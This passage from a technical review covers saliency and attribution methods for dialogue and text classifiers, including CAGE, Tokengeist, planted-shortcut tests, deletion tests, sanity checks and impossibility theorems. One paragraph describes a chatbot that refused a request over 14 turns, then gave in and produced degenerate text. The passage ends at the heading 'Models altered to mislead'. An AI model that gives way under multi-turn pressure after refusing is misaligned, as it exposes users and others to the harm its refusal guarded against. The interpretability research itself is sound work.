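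*Beyond Unsafe Detection* checks turn rankings more directly, because it has labels for the user turns that contain the evidence. In 146 conversations, it scored the earlier user turns by their effect on the log-probability of the first unsafe reply. Gradient times input reached an average precision of 83.1 out of 100, a measure that rises as labelled turns rank nearer the top. It ranked a labelled turn first in 71.6% of the 109 conversations that had one before the reply. A separate model trained for the task did better on both measures, with 91.5 and 83.5%. The gradient results are respectable for a method that needs no training, but matching the labels doesn't prove that the scores are faithful, since a chatbot may respond to a turn that the labels leave out.

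### Turns that pass on earlier ones

Suppose a chatbot reads the refund conversation, writes the note "The customer has not been paid", and then answers "yes" when asked whether to escalate. A gradient map for "yes" treats the note as fixed text, as it does any reasoning that a model writes before its label. The map can therefore give the note high scores and the complaint low ones, even though the note came from the complaint.

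The map correctly shows which text the final step responds to. It misleads only if the developer reads it as showing where the information came from. The same thing can happen with a BERT classifier when a human agent restates a complaint by writing "I'm sorry your refund hasn't arrived." The classifier may rely more on the restatement than on the complaint itself, and no further gradient can show why the agent wrote it.

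#### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that follows influence through the text a model has generated. It makes one map for each generated token or sentence, covering everything before it. It then sets the negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. For the refund conversation, the result might be:

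| Generated text | Complaint | Apology | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "yes" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A one-step map of "yes" that shows only the original conversation ranks the apology above the complaint, 0.2 to 0.1. CAGE also passes the note's 0.7 back to its sources. The complaint then gets $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$, and the apology gets $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$. With more steps, the method adds up the routes of every length:

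$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ is the table of scaled scores, with a row and a column for each piece of text, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because each piece can draw only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, applying it to five scoring methods, two of which used integrated gradients. In one task, the models solved arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and Walker and Ewetz measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, but for plain integrated gradients it clearly helped in only two of the four models and made almost no difference in the others. The measure also assumes that every relevant sentence matters about equally, which may not be how a model solves the problem.

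CAGE did better in all the reported deletion tests, but it can't make up for a poor underlying map. On a long question-answering task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CAGE improved the score for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better). Replacing one sentence at a time scored 0.341 without CAGE, though that method had an advantage because the test replaced sentences in the same way.

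Both steps in the scaling lose information. If the apology counts against escalation, its negative score becomes zero, so the final map doesn't show that effect. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because they can cancel or change sign repeatedly as they pass through several steps. Scaling each row to 1 also credits every generated sentence entirely to earlier text, even when the model wrote it largely from general knowledge.

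#### Tokengeist

Tang and colleagues trace influence between whole turns, in conversations where a chatbot also calls tools such as a booking database. In their example, an airline's chatbot tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A one-step map gives its highest score to turn 27, in which the database confirms that the booking is cancelled but returns nothing about insurance. The claim goes back to turn 24, where the chatbot worked out that the customer was eligible, based on the illness the customer mentioned in turn 23 and an insurance entry that the database had returned in turn 9.

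Tokengeist starts from the claim and finds the three highest-scoring earlier turns. If the chatbot wrote one of them, the method makes a new map for that turn and repeats the process, up to eight steps back. It goes from a tool's output to the turn that called the tool. It stops at anything a user or developer wrote. Finally, it discards links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

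The test set has 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. With averaged attention as the score, the one-step method found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and data set, and Tokengeist found between 82% and 94%. In the longer conversations, extending the one-step method with only the link from a tool's output to its call raised its share by at most 4 points, so that link was not the main cause of the difference.

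Distance is part of the reason one-step maps miss sources. In the shorter conversations, averaged attention found 65% of sources one step from the claim and within four turns of it. It found 30% of sources within four turns but two or three steps away, and 32% of sources one step away but at least ten turns back. Tokengeist found about 90% or more in all three cases.

These numbers do not carry over directly to gradient maps. Tang and colleagues tested scores based on attention, text similarity and removing sentences, but not gradients. Language models also produced the reference answers, and people checked some of them. The answers record which turns contain the information behind a claim, but a model may have used something else to produce it. The method can also trace a conversation using a model other than the one that wrote it, which is useful for closed systems but gives less evidence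 of how the original model reached its answer.

*Tokengeist*'s stopping rule is a particular problem for short replies. If the final answer relies on a customer's "No", the trace ends at that word because the customer wrote it. The agent's question appears in the result only if its own score was high enough.

#### Tracing features between turns

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses features averaged over each turn to trace what led to an output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a 14-turn conversation, a chatbot refused a request, then gave in, and finally produced degenerate text. The paper traced that text back to a feature for detecting adversarial prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons, domination and AI safety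 disclaimers in earlier turns.

This gives the developer topics instead of highlighted words, and a graph small enough to read. But it is a single case, and the researchers picked the path by hand from the strongest links. Averaging over a turn also makes length a problem again, because a feature that is active at one decisive word in a long turn has a low average.

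## Testing whether the highlighted tokens are the ones the model used

Any errors in the token scores carry over into the turn totals and traces through a conversation that are computed from them. Researchers check those scores by planting evidence in the training data, by removing the highlighted tokens and rerunning the model, or by scrambling the model's weights to see whether the map changes. The results don't all favour the same methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem", because conclusions vary between tasks and models.

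### Planted shortcuts

To control which tokens the classifier used, Bastings and colleagues added new ones to the vocabulary, such as #0 and #1, and inserted them at random positions in copies of ordinary texts. Under the simplest rule, a film review with #0 got the label 0 and a review with #1 got the label 1, regardless of its other words. The copies made the training set only 20% larger, so the classifier still had to learn the normal task from the other texts. When it labels a new review containing #0, we know that #0 is the reason, so a faithful map should rank that token first.

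Two harder rules involved pairs of tokens. In one, #0 or #1 determined the label only if a third planted token also appeared. In the other, #0 and #1 both appeared, and whichever came first determined the label. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single planted tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that a single planted token would not predict the label.

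BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data learned the rules. They correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing planted tokens. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50% of the same texts right, which is chance, so the labels couldn't have been predicted from the other words.

The main measure was precision. With one planted token, this is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. With two, it is the average share of the top two places filled by planted tokens. The table gives the range of BERT's precision over nine settings, each pairing one of the three rules with one of three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

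| Score | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1 or L2) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Signed mean of the gradient | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, [PAD] baseline | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, [MASK] baseline | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, [MASK] baseline | 0.27 | 0.80 |
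| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Gradient norms reached at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings. The other two results, 0.87 and 0.96, came from long reviews with two planted tokens. LIME, which hides random sets of tokens and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs, needed thousands of runs per text and still did worse overall.

The methods ranked differently on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Gradient times input found the single planted token every time, and its precision with two tokens ranged from 0.35 to 0.92. Gradient norms scored only 0.50 to 0.56 with two tokens, which is consistent with usually finding one and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Decoders such as Llama and Qwen also have residual connections, but the experiment didn't test any decoders, so the success of gradient norms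 on BERT is only weak evidence that they would work on a classifier built on one.

#### Clues in the failures

For BERT, the signed mean is only rounding error, yet it found planted tokens about 40% of the time, more often than expected. This is probably because rounding errors are larger where the gradient is larger, so the planted token gets an extreme score with a random sign. That score would put it at the top of the ranking half the time and at the bottom the other half.

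One test of this explanation is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted token. If it is right, the average depth with one planted token should be half the length of the text. With two, at least one is at the bottom in three cases out of four, so the average should be three quarters of the length, or 1.5 times as deep. A random ranking would give a ratio of about 1.33. For the signed mean of the logit gradient, the average depth on long reviews was 132 with one token and 203 and 206 with two. On toxic comments, it was 48 with one token and 70 and 72 with two. These ratios are all close to 1.5. The short reviews fit less well, with averages of 12 and 21.

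Oddly, gradient times input and zero-baseline integrated gradients had the same precision, to two decimals, in all nine BERT settings. Normalisation could explain this too. If the path to zero shrinks each token's whole summed embedding, the gradient grows but keeps its direction. Integrated gradients then equal gradient times input scaled by the same constant for every token, so both methods rank the tokens identically. This would also explain why 1,000 steps gave the same results as 100 with this baseline, and why logits gave the same results as probabilities.

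However, if the output doesn't change along the path, both scores are practically zero, so the rankings would depend on rounding errors or on the small constant in the normalisation formula. It isn't obvious that such rankings would agree so closely at every step. Bastings and colleagues also don't say whether they shrank the whole sum or only the token's own vector, and the argument fails if they shrank only the token's vector. The completeness check would help to settle whether normalisation is responsible, since the integrated gradients would add up to far too little if it is.

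#### From planted tokens to real dialogue

Bastings and colleagues don't say whether they ranked [CLS] and [SEP] with the other tokens, which matters to a developer whose map has a bright separator. If they did, a precision of 0.99 means that the planted token almost always scored higher than the special tokens. Otherwise, the result doesn't apply to bright separators. In the maps with [MASK] or [PAD] baselines, [CLS] and [SEP] could not outrank the planted token, because the baselines kept them unchanged, which made their scores zero.

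Planted tokens are also unusually easy to find, because a single token or a pair accounts for the entire label, while a real complaint may be spread over "refund", "never", "still" and an angry tone. Software also often gives new tokens short random embedding vectors, and normalisation makes gradients longer at shorter vectors, so a planted token could be bright partly because it is new. Texts containing only one token of a pair could serve as a control, because the token predicts nothing there and should be much less bright.

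Developers could adapt the method to conversations by making #1 determine the label only when the customer says it. A classifier that learned this rule would have to use both #1 and whatever marks the speaker. Developers could then check whether the map is bright at "Customer" or the nearest separator, knowing that one of these tokens matters.

### Removing the highlighted tokens

Deletion tests work on any classifier without special training data. If a map is right, keeping only the highlighted tokens should preserve the prediction, and removing them should weaken it. With $p$ as the probability of the predicted label, the two standard measures are

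$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{highlighted tokens only})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without highlighted tokens})$$

A good saliency map has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose the escalation classifier gives the refund conversation a probability of 0.95. If the highlighted tokens, "refund" and "never", give 0.85 on their own and the rest of the conversation gives 0.40, sufficiency is 0.10 and comprehensiveness is 0.55. Researchers usually average each score over several selection sizes, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

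Gradient norms look much weaker on tests of this kind. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) replaced tokens with the "unknown word" token, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted label changed. For BERT on short film reviews, they had to replace 50% of the tokens using gradient norms, 61% using a random order and 38% using integrated gradients. They had to replace only 22% using KernelSHAP, which estimates each token's average effect over many combinations of hidden tokens, but KernelSHAP has an advantage because it hides tokens in much the same way as the test does.

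The method that found planted tokens almost perfectly was thus only somewhat better than chance on ordinary reviews. Redundant evidence seems a better explanation for this than the missing sign, since a classifier can lose several words that support a label without changing its output. The missing sign could matter because removing a word that counts against the label makes the label more secure, but Zafar and colleagues found that restoring the sign by multiplying by the input made the results much worse in most cases.

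#### Inputs unlike the training data

A customer would not write "refund never", and a classifier trained on whole conversations has never had to label it. A common objection is that a drop in confidence might come from the damaged text instead of the lost information. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found this version of the objection too weak. They pointed out that, for a particular trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the drop.

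Their own objection is that a model's output on damaged text can depend on things the model didn't learn from data. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words, with [MASK] standing in for a removed word. Every test then compares a word's prediction with the prediction for [MASK], which never appeared in the classifier's training data. The prediction for [MASK] depends on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons. A score based on it misleads people, because they expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

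Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five different ways and measured how much accuracy a classifier lost with each. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with [MASK] or blocked all attention to them. On short film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with [MASK].

The better solution was to add to the training data a copy of every text with most of its tokens removed at random and its label unchanged. This improved accuracy on these damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average. One search procedure's comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points on the retrained classifiers, so a large part of its earlier score had depended on how the original classifiers handled unfamiliar input.

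Gradient methods scored poorly in the same paper's comparison, but the versions tested were weak. The plain gradient score was a signed sum of components, which for BERT is again rounding error. Integrated gradients used the [MASK] baseline and the probability, a combination that also did poorly with planted tokens. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 34 points for comprehensiveness, compared with 82 for LIME.

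A random search did even better, with 87 points. It tries hundreds of random selections and keeps the one that does best on the test itself. The best selections could also make a classifier more confident than the full text did, by as much as 20.8 points on a data set of medical trials. Such a selection does very well on the sufficiency measure, but its tokens needn't be the ones the classifier relied on when it had the whole text, because other words may have counted against the label.

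Retraining is also less useful for checking a classifier already in use, because it produces a different model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids this problem by hiding tokens throughout the original training, so the deployed model has already learned to handle missing words. Most dialogue classifiers weren't trained this way.

Special tokens make the problem worse in dialogue. An escalation classifier is trained only on conversations that have separators and speaker labels. If a map ranks [SEP] first, removing [SEP] may lower the probability sharply because the input no longer has the expected format. The map would then get a good comprehensiveness score even if the separator had nothing to do with the customer's complaint. It would be safer to keep the format tokens and test only the words, then examine the separators by patching their hidden states.

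#### Keeping the same amount of text

Some recent tests use the scores themselves instead of a cut-off. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score, replace the embeddings of the others with zeros, and measure how much the model's output distribution changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that a method whose scores are higher on average keeps more tokens, so it can get a better result just by leaving more of the text intact.

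The paper's correction raises all of a map's scores to a power $a$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens, and the test can be repeated for different values of $\pi$. For example, four tokens with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 have an average score of 0.4. In a second map, each score is half as large, so the average is 0.2. Raising the second map's scores to a power of about 0.54 brings their average up to 0.4 and gives 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29.

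The two maps now keep the same number of tokens on average, but their test results still differ because the power has flattened the second map. Both maps express the same relative importance, so the difference comes only from their scaling. Putting all maps on a common scale first avoids this.

The same paper used the corrected test to evaluate Grad-ELLM. With $w$ as the gradient at the last position's attention output, the method's score for token $i$ in each layer is

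$$H_i = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i\, w \cdot v_i\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the token's value vector. With the real attention weight as $\lambda_i$, the product would be gradient times input for the value vector. Grad-ELLM instead uses the match between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the input. A token with 95% of the attention then no longer overwhelms the rest, but the score also departs from what the model computed. The maximum discards evidence against the predicted token.

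On Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed the important tokens, and no method dominated when the test kept them. These results depend on zeroing embeddings, which was one of the more damaging ways to remove tokens in Hase and colleagues' BERT experiments. Comparing methods on the same amount of text is fairer, but the damaged text is still unnatural.

#### Comparing with random selections

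A comprehensiveness of 0.55 sounds impressive until one learns that removing any two words would lower the probability by 0.60. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each map's selection with 50 random selections of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens and compute how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{p(\text{kept tokens}) - p(\text{empty input})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{empty input})}$$

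In one example, a film review has a probability of 0.78 of being positive, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. Retention is the two words' increase over the empty input divided by the full review's increase, or $0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79$. If this is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%. A map no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

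Basu and Chakraborty also vary how they remove tokens, either deleting the rest of the text or filling the gaps with words from other texts, excluding words typical of a label. In the same example, filling the gaps lowers the win rate to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the deletion tests on four English data sets, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were for gradients. They call all 18 worse than random, but about half are within five points of 50%. The published confidence intervals extend up to about five points either way, so some of these win rates may be no different from chance.

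Gradient saliency failed clearly on reviews with words like "gorgeous, witty, seductive", where the scores for Llama 3.1 highlighted "a" and the win rate was 0%. The poor gradient maps generally favoured function words at the start of the sentence. This is consistent with the large gradients that reach early positions in decoders, although Basu and Chakraborty didn't trace the cause. They call the method "gradient" without specifying whether they used a norm, a signed mean or gradient times input. That choice made a very large difference in the shortcut test.

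Results also varied widely between models and tasks. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, gradient scores had a win rate of 97% for Llama 3.1 and 30% for GPT-2. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-2's win rate on that task from 15% to 69%. Developers who classify dialogues by prompting should therefore test maps with the exact prompt their system will use.

The method of removing tokens could also reverse a verdict. On the same task, attention scores for Llama 3.2 won 86% of comparisons when tokens were deleted but only 43% when the gaps were filled, while its gradient scores won about 83% either way. On long film reviews, filling the gaps mostly gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it so much. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as real uncertainty, which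 seems sensible.

The pattern also held in six other languages, but the languages can't be ranked from these results because the content of the texts mattered as well as the language. GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 16% on original French reviews and 38% on English reviews translated into French.

A further experiment on BERT compared gradient scores with 100 random selections of tokens per text. The gradient scores did better by a statistically significant margin in 57% of long film reviews but in none of the short ones. Such a margin is hard to reach in short texts, including the many dialogue turns under 20 tokens, because a fifth of a 20-token text is only four tokens and random selections will often include some of the same words.

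The random comparison partly answers the objection about damaged text, because the random selections are damaged too, though not necessarily to the same degree. If the map's selection contains both [SEP]s and a speaker label and most of the random ones don't, the map has an advantage unrelated to evidence. For dialogue, each random selection should contain as many separators, speaker labels and punctuation marks as the map's selection.

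### Scrambling the model

If a saliency map stays the same after the model has lost everything it learned, the map can't be explaining what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

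Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible because multiplying by the input copies the picture into the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a person could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

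Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because it highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. Passing isn't strong evidence, though, since a method that produced fresh random noise for every model would also pass.

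#### Text classifiers

The first results for text looked reassuring. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier from the top down. The integrated gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones as soon as the top layer was random. They suggest that the problem seen with images doesn't arise for text because each token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding components, and the copied input mostly cancels out in that sum. The experiment averaged results over only ten texts.

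Zafar and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion using gradient norms. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. They then replaced those layers in one classifier of each pair with random, untrained ones. For each text, they took the top quarter of tokens from each of two maps and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 14%.

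| Score | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

On average across four data sets and four encoders, a trained classifier's gradient-norm map was as similar to the map from a model with untrained top layers as it was to the map from another trained classifier that gave the same answer.

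The test left the encoder's weights alone, and this probably explains much of the result. Suppose the top consists of a single layer with weights $w$, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of rates at which the vector it reads changes with token $i$'s embedding. The gradient at the token is $J_i^\top w$. If the components of $w$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared norm is

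$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J_i^\top w\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{a,b} (J_i)_{ab}^2$$

The right-hand side depends only on the encoder, so a token that strongly affects the vector will tend to be bright for any label, even a meaningless one. The 69% overlap suggests that gradient norms respond weakly to how the top layers use the vector. It doesn't prove that they ignore what the classifier learned, because the encoder had also been fine-tuned for the task and may already have learned to give relevant words a large effect.

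The signs of the scores may help explain why the two text experiments seem to conflict. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared signed scores, which random top layers can reverse, while Zafar and colleagues compared norms. In the image experiments, too, signed scores stopped resembling the original much sooner than their absolute values did.

A developer can use the same idea to check why a separator is bright. They compute the escalation map, then randomize the top layer's weights a few dozen times and average the resulting gradient norms. If [SEP] is just as dominant in the average, its brightness comes from its general influence on the readout vector and isn't specific to escalation. If "never" has a much larger share in the real map than in the average, the trained layer is using the influence of "never" on that vector to choose the label.

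Zafar and colleagues also ran their deletion test on classifiers with untrained top layers. Every method still beat a random order, and KernelSHAP needed almost half as many replacements. A map can therefore score well on deletion even when the classifier's labels are meaningless, because it can correctly identify the tokens that affect an arbitrary output. Zafar and colleagues recommend using untrained models as a reference point for such tests.

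### When methods disagree

A developer without time for any of these tests would find it difficult to rely on what a few maps have in common, because the methods can disagree about the same token. In the "eastwood" review, gradient norms and gradient times input put the name at opposite ends of the ranking. Adding more methods didn't resolve the disagreement, because LIME also ranked the name lowest and integrated gradients put it in the middle.

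Part of this conflict may come from comparing signed scores with unsigned ones. The token ranked lowest by signed score can be the one that counts most strongly against the label. If the name is such a token, all the maps except the one from integrated gradients would mark it as important. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores avoids this confusion.

Methods can also differ in how widely they spread scores across tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) with integrated gradients on a classifier of harmful comments from news websites. SHAP concentrated its scores on a few insults and emotional words, while integrated gradients spread them over many tokens. In one harmless comment, the highest scores went to "away", "war" and "to".

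Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as sensitivity to context. This could be right, but they relied on selected examples and didn't measure faithfulness. A poor baseline or a noisy gradient could produce the same pattern. If a comment were wrongly flagged, a moderator would suspect a single trigger word from the SHAP map but the whole passage from the integrated gradients map.

The developer could start by removing "away" and "to" and rerunning the classifier. They should measure the change in the logit difference rather than in the probability, because the probability that this comment is harmless is 0.997, which is nearly saturated.

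Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because similar methods can share a fault. Gradient times input and zero-baseline integrated gradients had matching low scores in the shortcut test, which suggests they share one.

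## What a map leaves out about the model's reasoning, and how people use maps

Even if several methods agreed on a map and the map passed every faithfulness test, a developer would know only how much each token affected the output. They would not know what rule the classifier applied, because very different rules can produce the same map.

### One map, several rules

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two pieces of evidence, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The table gives the outputs of three simple rules.

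| Evidence present | Both needed: $x_1 x_2$ | Each adds half: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | Either is enough: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each piece of evidence 0.5 under all three rules. Along the path from the baseline, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $\alpha$. For $x_1 x_2$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, which averages 0.5 between 0 and 1. For $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the gradient is 0.5 everywhere. The last rule matches the earlier example of a customer who writes "never" twice, where each use also scored 0.5. The plain gradients at (1, 1) are 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three rules, respectively, but dividing each map by its largest score makes the first two maps identical.

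In the earlier exchange of "Has the refund arrived?" and "No.", let $x_1$ be the question and $x_2$ the reply. If one classifier requires both for escalation, "No" leads to escalation only after a question like this one. If another adds half for each, every "No" counts towards escalation, even after "Is there anything else?", and so does every question about a refund, even when the customer answers "Yes". A map that gives the question and the reply 0.5 each fits both classifiers.

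Four runs of the classifier can separate the rules. The developer runs the original exchange, changes the question, changes the reply, and changes both, then computes

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is 1 if both pieces are needed, 0 if each adds half, and −1 if either is enough. Suppose the difference between the escalation logits is 3 for the original exchange and −1 for the other three versions. Then $I = 3 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 4$, so the entire rise from −1 to 3 depends on having both pieces. Logits are better than probabilities here because the softmax is nonlinear and can make two independent effects look as if they depend on each other.

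### Places without concepts

A map also doesn't show why a bright token affects the classifier's output. "Never" could matter because it negates "came", or because angry customers often use the word. *Signal or noise?* describes the same problem in classifiers of heart recordings, where a map can highlight the part of a heartbeat called the T-wave without showing whether the relevant feature is its height, shape or timing.

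Nor does a bright token have to be related to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but help a model cancel noise in another input. Suppose the number of exclamation marks in a complaint is $a + h$, where $a$ reflects anger and $h$ is the customer's usual habit, and the number in the greeting is just $h$. A classifier can recover the anger by subtracting:

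$$s = (a + h) - h = a$$

The gradient is 1 for the complaint's count and −1 for the greeting's, so they look equally important. The map is correct, since the classifier does use the greeting. But a manager who concluded that enthusiastic greetings make escalation less likely would be wrong.

A saliency map also leaves out the steps between the tokens and the label. The classifier might infer that the refund is overdue, or it might just add up complaint words. It might also gather information about the complaint at a full stop before using it, and a model that writes out its reasoning may respond mainly to that text.

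*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats the question of which ideas affected an output as separate from the question of which tokens did. Its model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named concepts just before the output, so each logit is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to the logit of token $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. Such a model could report that "unpaid refund" added 1.8 to a logit, which no token map can do. The name of a concept can still be incomplete. The paper gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An ordinary BERT classifier has no such layer, so its developer has to infer the concept by editing the text.

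### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on what people can learn from attribution scores. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

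The theorem concerns a user who looks at a feature's score and tries to infer how the output would change if that feature moved a little. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside that range.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

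Under these assumptions, a model can combine any local behaviour with any score. For example, if a model has one feature, completeness means that its score is $F(x) - F(x')$. If the output is 3 at $x = 1$ and 5 at the baseline $x' = 0$, the score is −2, whether the output is rising or falling at $x = 1$.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who must choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any decision rule based only on the scores,

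$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no such rule beats guessing.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on a particular escalation classifier. Training may favour models whose scores are informative. The planted-token experiments suggest that this sometimes happens, since some versions of integrated gradients reliably found the planted words.

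Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular and three image data sets. They measured how well each method could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, and a pixel means much less on its own than a word does, so those results may not carry over to text.

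#### Plain gradients

Plain gradients don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients correctly identify sensitivity to small enough changes, but replacing a word is usually not a small change.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out more of the ways the model could label other inputs than the prediction alone does. They proved, for tabular data, that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have the given value and gradient at one input and still produce any labels elsewhere.

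Gradients become informative when there are limits on how steep and how curved the function can be. Let $z$ be the difference between the two escalation logits and $g$ its gradient. If the curvature is at most $M$, a change $\delta$ in the input satisfies

$$\left| z(x + \delta) - z(x) - g \cdot \delta \right| \le \frac{M}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Suppose $z$ is 3, the gradient has length 0.5, and $M$ is 0.2. A step of length 2 can lower $z$ by at most 1 through the slope and 0.4 through the curvature. $z$ stays at 1.6 or higher, so no step of that length can reverse the label. Developers rarely know $M$ for a transformer, though, so they usually can't draw this conclusion from a map.

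Old maps may also no longer apply once a developer retrains the escalation classifier. If "refund" and "never" often occur together in complaints, two equally accurate classifiers could rely on different words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In *Signal or noise?*, maps from heart-recording classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of just 0.52.

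#### Asking a specific question

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose the question is whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by more than $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. The chance of detecting such a change with $n$ random trials is at least

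$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features require roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%.

Questions about text are often narrower than this. Finding out whether the label would change if the customer had written "finally" takes one run.

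### Models altered to mislead

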